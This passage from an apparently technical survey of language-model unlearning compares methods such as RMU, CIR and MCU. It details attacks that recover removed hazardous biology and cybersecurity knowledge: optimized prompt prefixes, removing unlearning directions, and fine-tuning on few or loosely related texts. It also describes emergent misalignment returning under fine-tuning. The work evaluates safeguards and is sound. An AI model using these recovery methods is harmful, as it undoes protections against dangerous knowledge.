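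The average direction may not be perpendicular to the components, so the formula is an exact projection only if the developer first makes the vectors perpendicular. The forget loss is that of RMU or MLP Breaking, with $\mathcal{P}_\perp(h)$ replacing $h$ and, in MLP Breaking, $\mathcal{P}_\perp(h_o)$ also replacing $h_o$. Training then uses ordinary gradient steps.

Suppose the original MLP output is $(10, 2, 1)$ and the first coordinate is dominant. The MLP Breaking loss reaches zero if the output becomes $(-0.5, 2, 1)$, because the dot product of the two outputs is $-5 + 4 + 1 = 0$. Only the dominant coordinate has changed, and by the recovery formula an attacker can quickly change it back. MCU computes its loss only from the other two coordinates, $(2, 1)$, so the loss stays at 1 until they change, for example to $(-1, 2)$.

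Xiao and colleagues tested MCU mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, using 203 cybersecurity questions and 144 biology questions from WMDP, and a set of twentieth-century events with their dates. After unlearning all of this material, they fine-tuned the model on 80% of each set, for 100 epochs on the WMDP questions and 30 on the dates, and measured accuracy on the other 20%. They report the peak of the smoothed accuracy curve.

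| Accuracy before → after relearning, % | Cybersecurity | Biology | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 33.0 → 64.3 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7 → 43.3 | 32.2 → 39.5 | 31.7 → 33.7 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0 → 52.0 | 29.1 → 57.5 | 29.0 → 49.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
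| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2 → 28.5 | 25.9 → 31.4 | 26.6 → 36.9 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

Most of the resistance to relearning comes from CIR. Adding MCU to MLP Breaking lowers accuracy after relearning by 1 to 4 points, while adding CIR lowers it by 12 to 29. CIR also keeps MMLU accuracy within about half a point of the original model's 65.1%. Adding MCU to CIR lowers accuracy after relearning by another 3 to 9 points, but on cybersecurity SAM does better than MCU. The held-out fifth of the WMDP sets has only about 41 cybersecurity and 29 biology questions, so many of these gaps amount to one or two questions. Xiao and colleagues also chose $K$ partly by looking for low accuracy after relearning, so that accuracy is not fully held-out.

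A control experiment gives better evidence that the choice of directions matters. On top of CIR, Xiao and colleagues removed the top 32 directions, the next 32 or 32 random ones from the cybersecurity loss. Accuracy after relearning was 31.6%, 36.9% and 37.6%, respectively, and the last two were no better than CIR alone. The biology results followed the same order. Adding MCU to CIR also lowered accuracy after relearning on all three sets in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B.

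In their adaptive attack, an attacker who has the original model trains the unlearned one to reproduce the original's MLP activations on 80% of the forget set.

| Accuracy before → after the attack, % | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 25.2 → 58.6 | 35.1 → 64.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 19.1 → 35.8 | 20.5 → 31.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.8 → 28.7 | 23.9 → 28.0 |

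The attack reversed all of gradient ascent's unlearning, and MCU resisted it best. Against the two filtered methods, it recovered about as much as ordinary relearning had, sometimes slightly less, although Xiao and colleagues call it a strictly stronger threat. An attacker who has the original model has no reason to attack the edited one, so the experiment is more useful as a check on whether the original activations on some questions bring back the answers to others.

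### Where RepSelect and MCU disagree

Both groups find that plain unlearning and a fine-tuning attacker change the model in the same few high-variance directions. Sondej and colleagues measured this in the weights. Among the top directions they analyzed in one layer of Llama, the first 50 contained 34% of the attacker's update, 33–41% of the updates from four unlearning methods, and about 6% of RepSelect's update.

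They disagree about what the other directions contain. Sondej and colleagues call the low-variance directions specific to the forget set, but their measurements suggest the opposite. In layer 10 of Llama, the ten highest-variance directions carry 19.3% of the variance on hazardous biology text and 4.5% on ordinary biology text, a ratio of 4.3. For directions 300 to 400, the shares are 5.0% and 3.6%, a ratio of 1.4. The high-variance directions therefore distinguish hazardous text from ordinary text better than the low-variance ones do. Editing them still does more harm, because each also carries far more of the variance of ordinary text.

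This reasoning does not depend on the weak directions being special, and it fits the variant that Sondej and colleagues now recommend, which takes the directions from the retain set's gradient and divides by the square of their strengths. Xiao and colleagues describe the minor components as details of individual texts, which are not necessarily specific to the forget set.

The two accounts also conflict over what filtering the weight update achieves. When Xiao and colleagues applied CIR, the MLP outputs still changed most along the dominant components, and relearning still reversed those changes most readily. RepSelect filters updates similarly, so its outputs may also change along dominant components. The measurements are compatible because Sondej and colleagues measured the vectors entering the MLP matrices, while Xiao and colleagues measured the vectors coming out. An update can act on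 a minor direction of the input and change the output along a dominant one. But CIR made models much harder to restore without shifting the output changes to minor components, so the share of change in minor components cannot fully explain why relearning fails.

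## Where removed concepts reappear

Methods that change only certain layers, neurons or features rely on a concept staying where the developer found it. When fine-tuning brings back the answers, as it partly did for the concepts that Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased, the recovered accuracy doesn't show whether the concept returned to the edited neurons or appeared in others. To find out, researchers have to locate the concept both before the edit and after the model recovers. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) did this for place names.

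### Removing half of a model's neurons

The researchers used three small models: DistilBERT (66 million parameters), DistilGPT2 (82 million) and GPT-2. The paper lists GPT-2 at 1.5 billion parameters, but its results cover only 12 layers, the depth of the smallest GPT-2, which has about 124 million. The researchers trained each model for three epochs (passes over the data) on named entity recognition, which means marking the words in a text that name people, places, organizations or other things.

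A "neuron" in this study is one entry of the hidden state at one layer, so DistilBERT has 768 in each of its six layers and another 768 in its token embeddings. To find the neurons tied to places, Lo and colleagues ran the model on sentences with a concept label for each word and scored each neuron $i$ by

$$r_i = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[h_i \mid \text{place name}] - \mathbb{E}[h_i \mid \text{other word}]\,\big|$$

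where $h_i$ is the neuron's activation. A neuron that averages 0.9 on place names and 0.2 on other words scores 0.7. They pruned the top half of all neurons in this ranking by setting their weights to zero. Then they retrained the model on the same task for eight epochs and ranked the neurons again along the way.

They tracked the concept with two measures. Saliency is a neuron's position in the ranking, rescaled so that the top 100 neurons score 1. Similarity compares what a neuron responds to before pruning and after retraining. They took the five tokens that activated the neuron most in each model, converted them to word vectors, averaged each set of five, and computed the cosine similarity of the two averages. They counted values above 0.5 as a meaningful relationship.

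Saliency is a rank, so about half of the neurons score above 0.5 in any model, including one that never learned the concept. Saliency can help locate where the concept is strongest, but determining whether the concept came back requires the task scores.

### How quickly performance returned

The F1 score combines the share of marked names that are right with the share of real names that the model finds. A perfect score is 1.

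| F1 score | Before pruning | Pruned | 2 epochs of retraining | 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place neurons pruned: all names | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilBERT, place neurons pruned: places only | 0.959 | 0.049 | 0.941 | 0.955 |
| DistilBERT, person neurons pruned: persons only | 0.965 | 0.020 | 0.947 | 0.949 |
| DistilGPT2, place neurons pruned: all names | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
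| DistilGPT2, random neurons pruned: all names | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

Pruning made DistilBERT lose the whole task, not just the ability to recognize places, but the model regained nearly all of it in two epochs of retraining. Lo and colleagues call this ability to recover neuroplasticity and emphasize its speed. But the original training had taken only three epochs, and the retraining used the same kind of labeled data, which marks thousands of places. The result shows that the remaining neurons can relearn the task, but not that traces of it survived the pruning. Measuring such traces would require pruning a model that had never learned the task, training it the same way, and comparing the two.

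In DistilGPT2, random pruning did more damage than pruning the place neurons, so the ranking did not identify the half of the neurons that mattered most to performance. Lo and colleagues take the random control as confirmation that rapid recovery is specific to pruning concept neurons. But in their table, the randomly pruned model gained 0.11 in its first two epochs, compared with 0.07 for the model without its place neurons.

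### Which layers and neurons took over

Lo and colleagues conclude that pruned concepts move from later layers to earlier ones. Their evidence is how the salient neurons, those scoring above 0.5, are spread over the layers before pruning and after retraining:

| Layer | DistilBERT, place neurons pruned, % | DistilGPT2, place neurons pruned, % | DistilGPT2, random neurons pruned, % |
|---|---|---|---|
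| 0 (embeddings) | 12.3 → 9.0 | 1.0 → 0.0 | 0.1 → 3.3 |
| 1 | 11.4 → 13.5 | 15.8 → 15.0 | 15.5 → 5.9 |
| 2 | 10.4 → 16.3 | 14.9 → 17.7 | 17.8 → 14.1 |
| 3 | 11.4 → 16.3 | 13.7 → 19.1 | 19.3 → 15.6 |
| 4 | 13.5 → 20.1 | 14.2 → 19.7 | 19.3 → 17.5 |
| 5 | 19.0 → 16.0 | 14.5 → 20.7 | 21.0 → 15.3 |
| 6 | 22.1 → 9.0 | 25.8 → 7.8 | 7.0 → 28.3 |

DistilBERT fits the conclusion best, since its peak moves from layer 6 to layer 4. Part of this shift may only reflect how many neurons remained in each layer, because pruning removed the most where the concept was strongest. The remaining neurons in the last layers still ranked highest. When Lo and colleagues repeated the experiment with person names, the concept spread to the middle layers but also stayed in the last ones, with a mean saliency of 0.76 in layer 3, 0.80 in layers 4 and 5, and 0.87 in layer 6.

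The two DistilGPT2 columns start from the same kind of trained model, but their figures before pruning disagree: the last layer has 25.8% of the salient neurons in the place-neuron column and 7.0% in the random column. The random column's "before" figures nearly match the place-neuron column's "after" figures, so one of the published tables probably has its columns reversed. If it is the place-neuron table, the concept moved toward the last layer. The last layer's share also rose in GPT-2, from 0.8% to 11.2%.

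During retraining, neuron 4148 in layer 5 of DistilBERT took on the pruned concept and recovered part of its old role. It originally responded most to "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After two epochs of retraining, its top tokens were "Palestinian", "Maltese", "Egyptian", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus". After eight, they were "Maltese", "Malaysian", "Bronze", "Egyptian" and "Nordic". In the experiment with person names, a neuron that had responded to "exist", "investment" and "dog" kept "exist" and added "Hoover" and "Spencer".

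Such mixing makes a second removal harder, because pruning neuron 4148 again would also remove whatever "Bronze" stood for.

### Spare copies and related meanings

Redundancy is one reason a concept can come back. Lo and colleagues pruned the top half of their ranked neurons. The highest-ranked neurons that remained responded to places almost as strongly as the lowest-ranked ones removed, so retraining only had to strengthen the remaining ones. Larger models also have spare capacity. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam and Tausif-Ul-Islam (2026) pruned neurons from models specialized for mathematics or code, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Accuracy dropped sharply once they had pruned more than 15–20% of the neurons. Fine-tuning recovered much of the loss, but the recovered accuracy alone does not show which neurons were responsible.

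Lo and colleagues favor another explanation, that some neurons are "primed" because they already carry a related meaning. In DistilBERT, neurons with high saliency after retraining also tended to have high similarity. But the relationship across layers ran the other way in the experiment with person names, where average similarity fell from 0.93 in the embeddings to 0.04 in layer 6, while saliency was highest in layer 6. Lo and colleagues warn against drawing a definite link. A neuron would also have high similarity if it had responded to places all along and learned nothing new.

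Better evidence for priming comes from a task whose mechanism researchers have traced in more detail. Given "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to", GPT-2 Small uses a few attention heads, called name movers, to copy "Rebecca" to the output. Other heads, called backup name movers, do the copying if someone disables the usual ones. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, fine-tuned the model on this task for three epochs. One of the backup heads turned into a regular name mover, and its contribution to the correct name's score rose from 0.4 to 1.8.

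### Compensation without training

Backup heads can compensate for removed components without any training. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this compensation in *The Hydra Effect*, using a model with 7 billion parameters and 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's output adds to the answer's score when passed straight through the output matrix. The total effect is how far the score falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on a different prompt and let the later layers recompute their outputs.

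For most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because the later layers also lose an input they rely on. When McGrath and colleagues disabled an attention layer in the middle of the network, the later layers together restored about 70% of the lost score.

When McGrath and colleagues removed an attention layer from a language model, later layers made up for part of the loss. Some of this compensation came from a later attention layer that increased its own contribution, which they named the Hydra effect after the monster that grows new heads. The rest came from late MLP blocks that normally lower the score of the leading answer. Suppose an attention layer adds 1 to that score and a later MLP block responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the attention layer also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3.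 The network appears to have repaired itself, although no component has taken over the removed layer's work.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the study of self-repair to single attention heads in several model families, using text like their training data. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, Rushing and Nanda count the other 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair in many heads, but it was incomplete and varied so much between tokens that removing a head sometimes improved the prediction.

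Some of it is a side effect of arithmetic. The model's final rescaling step divides the hidden state by a factor $S$ that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the hidden state, so the factor shrinks to $S'$ and all the remaining contributions grow:

$$\Delta\text{score} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct}$$

If the right token's score is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and $S/S' = 1.02$, removing the head changes the score by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$, so a 2% change in scale makes up for more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider this only a rough guide. Much of the remaining repair comes from a few MLP neurons that stop lowering the score, and these neurons vary with the prompt.

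*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven families of open models, each layer's output partly reverses the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about $-0.2$, even when nothing has been removed. Models learn this correction during pretraining, and it grows with the size of the earlier layer's output. An edit that weakens one layer should therefore also weaken the next layer's correction, which would hide part of the edit's effect.

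### Compensation, relocation and return in place

Compensation happens within a single run of the model, using only what other components already compute, and leaves the weights unchanged. Relocation changes the weights through training on data that rewards the concept, and it can give neurons a role they did not have before. A tester can distinguish the two by measuring the model immediately after the removal and again after retraining. DistilBERT scored 0.034 right after pruning, so compensation had achieved almost nothing and the recovery came from training. DistilGPT2 still scored 0.385 right after pruning, down from 0.434, so most of its ability had never depended on the pruned neurons.

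A concept can also come back in its original place. Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on sentences with wrong names, which changed what the name mover heads did but did not delete them. After they retrained the model on correct sentences, the same heads did the same work again, often more strongly than before. They saw the same pattern in a number-comparison task. The pruning experiment may have turned out differently because zeroing a neuron's weights leaves nothing for training to restore, while a small shift in the weights leaves the old mechanism easy to recover.

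The direct evidence on where a removed concept goes comes from models with at most a few hundred million parameters and mostly from one task, recognizing names. No study seems to have traced unlearned knowledge to a new place in a model with billions of parameters. The closest is a study of a behavior in Llama 3.1 8B. Fine-tuning this model on bad financial advice makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, picked 20 sparse autoencoder features at layer 20 that could both cause and undo this behavior when they adjusted them. During fine-tuning, they penalized any rise in these features above the original model's level:

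$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \max\big(0,\; z_k - z_k^{\text{base}}\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $z_k$ is the activation of feature $k$. For features whose activation falls as the behavior develops, the penalty has the opposite sign inside the bracket. After one epoch of fine-tuning, the model gave harmful answers to 40% of test prompts without the penalty and 2.8% with a strong penalty, but 12% of its answers with the strong penalty were incoherent.

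When training continued for more epochs, the harmful answers gradually returned, even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu investigated how the model got around the penalty. Freezing all layers after layer 20 did not prevent the return, so the model did not need to change those layers. Replacing the hidden state at layer 20 with the original model's for each generated token eliminated the harmful answers, so the signal behind them was already present at that layer. A new search at layer 20 found other features that could steer the behavior, and penalizing these together with the old ones kept the rate of harmful answers lower.

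This relocation happened under training pressure, because the fine-tuning data rewarded bad advice throughout. In unlearning, the retain loss can create similar pressure when the retain set overlaps with the forget set, as it does for virology. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also can't fully rule out that the original features changed meaning, since their main check was that the autoencoder still reconstructed the hidden states well.

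### What a localized criterion can miss

Suppose a developer finds 200 neurons that respond to Carmen Montenegro's genre and trains the model until all 200 stay inactive on questions about her. This fully meets the objective, but "historical fiction" may still reach the output through neurons just below the selection threshold, an attention head that acts only when others fail, or features that formed during this training.

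Compensation can also mislead the initial search for components to edit. A developer who ranks components by how much the answer worsens when each is removed will overlook a head if later layers compensate for its removal, and may leave it out of the edit.

To find where a concept has reappeared, the developer should repeat the search from scratch on every layer of the edited model, because the next layer may cancel what a single layer shows. The developer should compare raw scores such as $r_i$, not ranks, with those of a model that never learned the concept. If the model will be open to fine-tuning, the developer also needs to search again after a relearning test, because different neurons may carry the concept by then.

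## Whether these objectives resist attempts to recover the knowledge

Li and colleagues searched for a prompt that would make a model reveal hazardous biology knowledge after RMU, and found none. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) changed the search, ran it on a smaller RMU model, and raised accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 29.9% to 53.9%. Developers have little reason to keep looking once the usual attacks fail, so tests by outsiders are better evidence than the robustness figures developers report for their own methods.

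### Hidden knowledge and new learning

Fine-tuning is the hardest test for most methods, but if an unlearned model answers correctly afterwards, the fine-tuning may have either recovered the old knowledge or taught it again. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test to distinguish the two.

They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, the model's original weights would differ a little. After successful unlearning, they should not differ in any predictable way. With $Y$ as the answer, $\theta$ as the trained weights and $U$ as the unlearning procedure, the condition is

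$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

The definition only makes sense for facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

Nobody can compute this quantity for billions of weights, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. The developer unlearns two sets of facts, $T$ and $V$. The attacker, who sees only $T$, fine-tunes the model on it and then tests the model on questions about $V$. The facts have to be independent, so that learning the year of one event doesn't help with the year of another. Correct answers about $V$ must then come from knowledge still in the weights. Earlier relearning tests counted the steps or examples needed to restore accuracy, but no one could say how many steps would show that the knowledge was gone. Because the facts are independent, the attacker can also train for a long time on many of them without the training revealing the answers about $V$.

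Deeb and Roger gave the attacker four-fifths of the facts (628) and kept the other fifth (157) for the test. They used the years of twentieth-century events, a version of WMDP without overlapping questions, MMLU subjects grouped into categories with little in common, and the birthdays of invented people. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences and tested them as multiple-choice questions, so suppressing a single format would not be enough to hide the facts.

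To check that the facts in $T$ don't help predict those in $V$, they took a model that had never seen the invented birthdays and fine-tuned it on $T$. Its best accuracy on $V$ was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Luck probably explains some of that difference, because the learning rate and epoch were chosen for their accuracy on $V$ itself.

### What empty hidden states guarantee

An internal objective could make knowledge harder to recover because later layers can only use information that earlier layers pass on. If the hidden states at layer 15 no longer carry Carmen Montenegro's genre, the remaining layers cannot extract it, whatever the wording of the question or the language of the answer. Output-level training does not provide this protection, as Xiang and colleagues showed by restoring suppressed knowledge with a single added vector.

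But the hidden state $R(x)$ is computed from the weights and a prompt $x$. If the prompt doesn't reveal the answer, the data-processing inequality gives

$$I(R(x);\, Y) \le I(U(\theta);\, Y)$$

An objective that removes a fact from hidden states can leave it in the weights, because the loss covers only the prompts in the forget set. Removing the fact from the weights would remove it from every hidden state.

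Suppose one weight stores Montenegro's genre by adding 3 to a coordinate of the hidden state whenever a prompt mentions her. Training could reduce that weight to zero. It could also leave the weight alone and add a detector $d(x)$ that is 1 on text like the forget set and smaller elsewhere:

$$h(x) = 3 - 3\,d(x)$$

On the forget set, $h = 0$, so no probe can recover the genre. On a prompt that only partly activates the detector, with $d(x) = 0.2$, the coordinate is 2.4 and a probe can read the genre again. Fine-tuning can bring the fact back just by weakening the detector. If 20 authors share the detector, fine-tuning on a few of them also brings back the facts about the others.

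Retraining on $T$ works best when a method hides the facts through a shared mechanism like this one. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that it might fail if a method hid each fact in a separate part of the network. Low accuracy on $V$ therefore does not prove that the facts were gone from the weights, although high accuracy shows that they were still there.

### Retraining on some facts brings back the rest

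Deeb and Roger applied the test to Llama 3 8B after three methods. RMU is the only one with an internal objective. The other two are gradient difference (GradDiff) and training on statements that contain each wrong answer. They set each method's strength so that retain accuracy fell by no more than 5%, and then computed

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining}}$$

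For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was above 88% for every method. This rate does not subtract guessing, so it somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back. If the original model scored 70%, a model that only guessed would have a rate of 36%, and a rate of 88% would mean that about 81% of the accuracy above chance had come back. That is still most of the knowledge, and RMU's internal objective did not prevent its recovery.

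The retain loss does not explain the failure either. Retraining still restored high accuracy on the forgotten years even when RMU was strong enough to cut retain accuracy to 25%. Deeb and Roger also recovered most of the lost accuracy from the Zephyr model that RMU's developers had released. RepNoise, which was built to withstand fine-tuning, failed as well. With a wider search over learning rates and training lengths, fine-tuning a model supplied by RepNoise's developers reached accuracy as high as fine-tuning the original model.

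To test whether retraining could recover well-hidden facts, researchers taught a model invented birthdays while changing only the first half of its layers. They then unlearned some of the birthdays while changing only the second half, so the facts had to remain in the weights. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays and stayed at 82% on the others. Retraining quickly raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to 83%.

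For birthdays taught in the ordinary way, by contrast, the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, but remained high for RMU. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in a short fine-tuning phase are stored more superficially in the weights and are easier to erase, though they tested only one such data set. If they are right, benchmarks such as TOFU, which teach a model invented facts just before unlearning them, overstate how well a method would prevent the recovery of knowledge from pretraining.

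### Undoing RMU with few or no weight changes

Łucki and colleagues also used the released Zephyr model. They compared it with NPO and with a model they trained with DPO to refuse questions about the same hazardous subjects. Refusal training does not try to remove knowledge, so it is the baseline unlearning should beat. They counted unlearning as a failure if any attack recovered significant accuracy, either without changing the weights or by fine-tuning on data nearly unrelated to the knowledge.

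| Accuracy on WMDP biology, % (original model: 64.4) | What the tester needs | RMU | NPO | DPO refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Logit lens, best layer | Hidden states | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Optimized prompt prefix | Weights for the search, prompts afterwards | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Removing the unlearning direction at each layer | Control of hidden states, original model | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
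| Pruning selected weights | Weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set texts | Weights | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set texts | Weights | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |

RMU was the most resistant to the logit lens and the least resistant to every other attack, even compared with refusal training. The lens reads hidden states that still contain RMU's random vector. Removing one direction per layer restored the model's original accuracy, so the weights still held essentially all the knowledge that these questions test. The pruning result fits this explanation, since the weights that Łucki and colleagues identified as responsible for RMU's effect made up 0.9% of the model, compared with 2.0% for NPO.

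Łucki and colleagues optimized the prefix on six questions, and it then worked across the benchmark. Finding the prefix requires the model's weights, but anyone who can prompt the model can then use it, so it matters most for hosted models, the setting for which Li and colleagues designed RMU.

NPO's better results are partly a side effect of damage to the model's general capabilities. NPO lowered MMLU accuracy from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU lowered it only to 57.1%. NPO's advantage also disappeared when Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned on more text. With 1,000 examples from the retain set, all three models recovered fully.

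### Relearning from loosely related text

An attacker may not have the original model or any of the forgotten answers. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, assume only that the attacker can fine-tune the unlearned model, either with its weights or through a provider's fine-tuning service. Shankar and colleagues classify relearning with small data sets as gray-box access, between prompting alone and full control of the model.

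The fine-tuning text in these tests is related to the forgotten subject but does not contain the answers. In one test, Hu and colleagues used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5 forget ten TOFU authors, then fine-tuned it on questions about a single book by one of them. The model again named another of his books, *Le Petit Sultan*. In another test, Llama 2 7B recalled the name Hermione Granger after fine-tuning on Harry Potter excerpts that never mention her. Relearning recovered the missing names more than 70% of the time when unlearning had been light, but recovery became harder as unlearning went further. More relearning did not always help, and on TOFU the success rate dropped after 40 steps.

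For hazardous biology, the fine-tuning text came from public articles on general topics. A language model graded the answers, and in one published example the grade fell from 8 to 1 after unlearning and returned to 8 after relearning. The grade measures an answer's relevance to the question, so fluent text on the right subject could score high even if its details were wrong. Multiple-choice accuracy would be stronger evidence that the model had recovered the facts.

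Hu and colleagues name only output-level methods, so their results show the weakness that internal objectives should fix. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports a similar case, in which gradient ascent lowered a score for Yi-6B from 78.9 to 0 and relearning returned it to 78.2. Deeb and Roger's results for RMU suggest that training on hidden states did little to fix this weakness.

### Eight methods under the same attacks

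Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) provide the broadest comparison in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B Instruct and tested each resulting model against five attacks that change only the prompt and six that alter the model's hidden states or weights. The table shows the version of each unlearning method with the best balance of forgetting and general ability. MT-Bench scores are out of 10.

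| Accuracy on WMDP biology, % | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 7.1 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
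| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 7.8 |

Latent adversarial training perturbs a model's hidden states during training to make it more robust, PB&J uses projections of the activations, and TAR is meant to make a model resist tampering. All the fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 points. Only TAR resisted the attacks, but the model scored 1.2 on MT-Bench and could barely hold a conversation.

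Among the methods that left a usable model, RMU resisted tampering best, but tampering still restored about 70% of the accuracy that RMU had removed. With ELM, which trains on outputs, tampering restored all of the lost accuracy. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran a relearning test on other models and concepts, and RMU again resisted better than ELM. Changing hidden states may therefore add some resistance, but the effect was small in both tests.

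Che's co-authors include the lead developers of ELM and RepNoise and several of the researchers behind latent adversarial training, so the comparison is not an independent test of those methods. The full recovery of knowledge from models unlearned with ELM is still credible, because developers have no reason to exaggerate their own method's failure. The overlap does not affect the results for RMU and representation rerouting.

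Internal objectives look much better against prompt attacks. The best prompt attack raised accuracy by 1 point for RepNoise, 2 for representation rerouting and 8 for RMU, compared with 14 for ELM. But it also raised accuracy by only 2 points for gradient difference, an output-level method, probably because that model could hardly write. Che and colleagues also used existing prompt attacks without adapting them to unlearning. Łucki and colleagues adapted a prompt search to unlearning, and it raised RMU's accuracy on Zephyr by 24 points. The models differ, so the gap doesn't measure how much adapting an attack helps, but it is a reason not to treat 8 points as the limit.

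Che and colleagues suggest using fine-tuning to estimate how badly a hosted model might fail against prompts that no one has found yet. On 64 of the 65 models they tested, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. On 60 of the 65, it also recovered at least as much as a private attack run by the UK AI Security Institute, which most of the researchers could not see. Fine-tuning therefore gives a cautious estimate for this one model family, but a developer would still have to check whether that holds for others.

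### Outside tests of newer methods

Xiao and colleagues ran Deeb and Roger's relearning test on MCU and competing methods, some of which Deeb and Roger had not tried. RMU failed the test again, even though unlearning biology had cut the model's MMLU accuracy from 65.1% to 45.5%.

Their results for CIR, which other researchers developed, are the best outside evidence that an internal objective can resist relearning. How much CIR's filter helps depends on the loss that produces the update:

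| Accuracy before → after retraining, % | Cybersecurity | Biology | Dates of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0 → 50.5 | 27.9 → 47.6 | 30.7 → 37.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |

The filter made little difference on the two WMDP subjects with RMU's loss, but it kept biology close to chance with MLP Breaking, possibly because a long added vector satisfies most of RMU's loss but does not lower MLP Breaking's. When MLP Breaking was used without the filter, the knowledge came back almost completely, so neither the loss nor the filter was enough alone. Xiao and colleagues built their own method on CIR, which gave them a reason to tune CIR well. They did not test jailbreak prompts or rounding of the weights.

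### Results by method

The next table lists, for each method, the test that recovered the most knowledge or came closest to the method's weak point. Percentages are accuracy on WMDP biology unless the entry gives another measure, and the original model's score is in parentheses. "Developers only" marks a result from the people who built the method.

| Method | Kind of objective | Strongest test | Who ran it | Result |
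|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | Output-level | Fine-tuning on 1,000 retain-set texts | Łucki and colleagues | 29.5% → full recovery (64.4%) |
| ELM | Output-level, with a novice as target | Fine-tuning on related text without the answers | Gur-Arieh and colleagues | 21% → 103% of the original score |
| RMU | Random target for hidden states | Removing one direction per layer, weights unchanged | Łucki and colleagues | 29.9% → 64.7% (64.4%) |
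| Representation rerouting | Orthogonal hidden states | Best of six tampering attacks | Che and colleagues | 26% → 66% (70%) |
| RepNoise | Noise as target | Retraining on some of the facts | Deeb and Roger | As high as the original model |
| MLP Breaking | Orthogonal MLP outputs | Retraining on 80% of the facts | Xiao and colleagues | 29.9% → 58.8% (64.0%) |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | The same, with filtered updates | Retraining on 80% of the facts | Xiao and colleagues | 22.1% → 29.7% (64.0%) |
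| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | The same, with a filtered loss | Retraining on 80% of the facts | Developers only | Cybersecurity: 25.9% → 31.6% (57.6%) |
| RepSelect | One filtered update | Fine-tuning on related hazardous facts | Developers only | Probability per answer token: 2.0% → 3.8% (16.8%) |
| PISCES | Features removed from the weights | Fine-tuning on related text without the answers | Developers only | Llama: 7.7% → 65.4% of the original score |
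| Lookup-layer training | Localization | Fine-tuning on half of the edited athletes | Developers only | About 20% of the other half's sports |
| PARS | Generative probes | 75 steps of fine-tuning | Developers only | News passages, word overlap: 0.9 → 26.8 (56.3) |
| REPO | Adversarial discriminator | Removing the unlearning direction | Developers only | Toxicity: 0.206 → 0.308 (0.513) |
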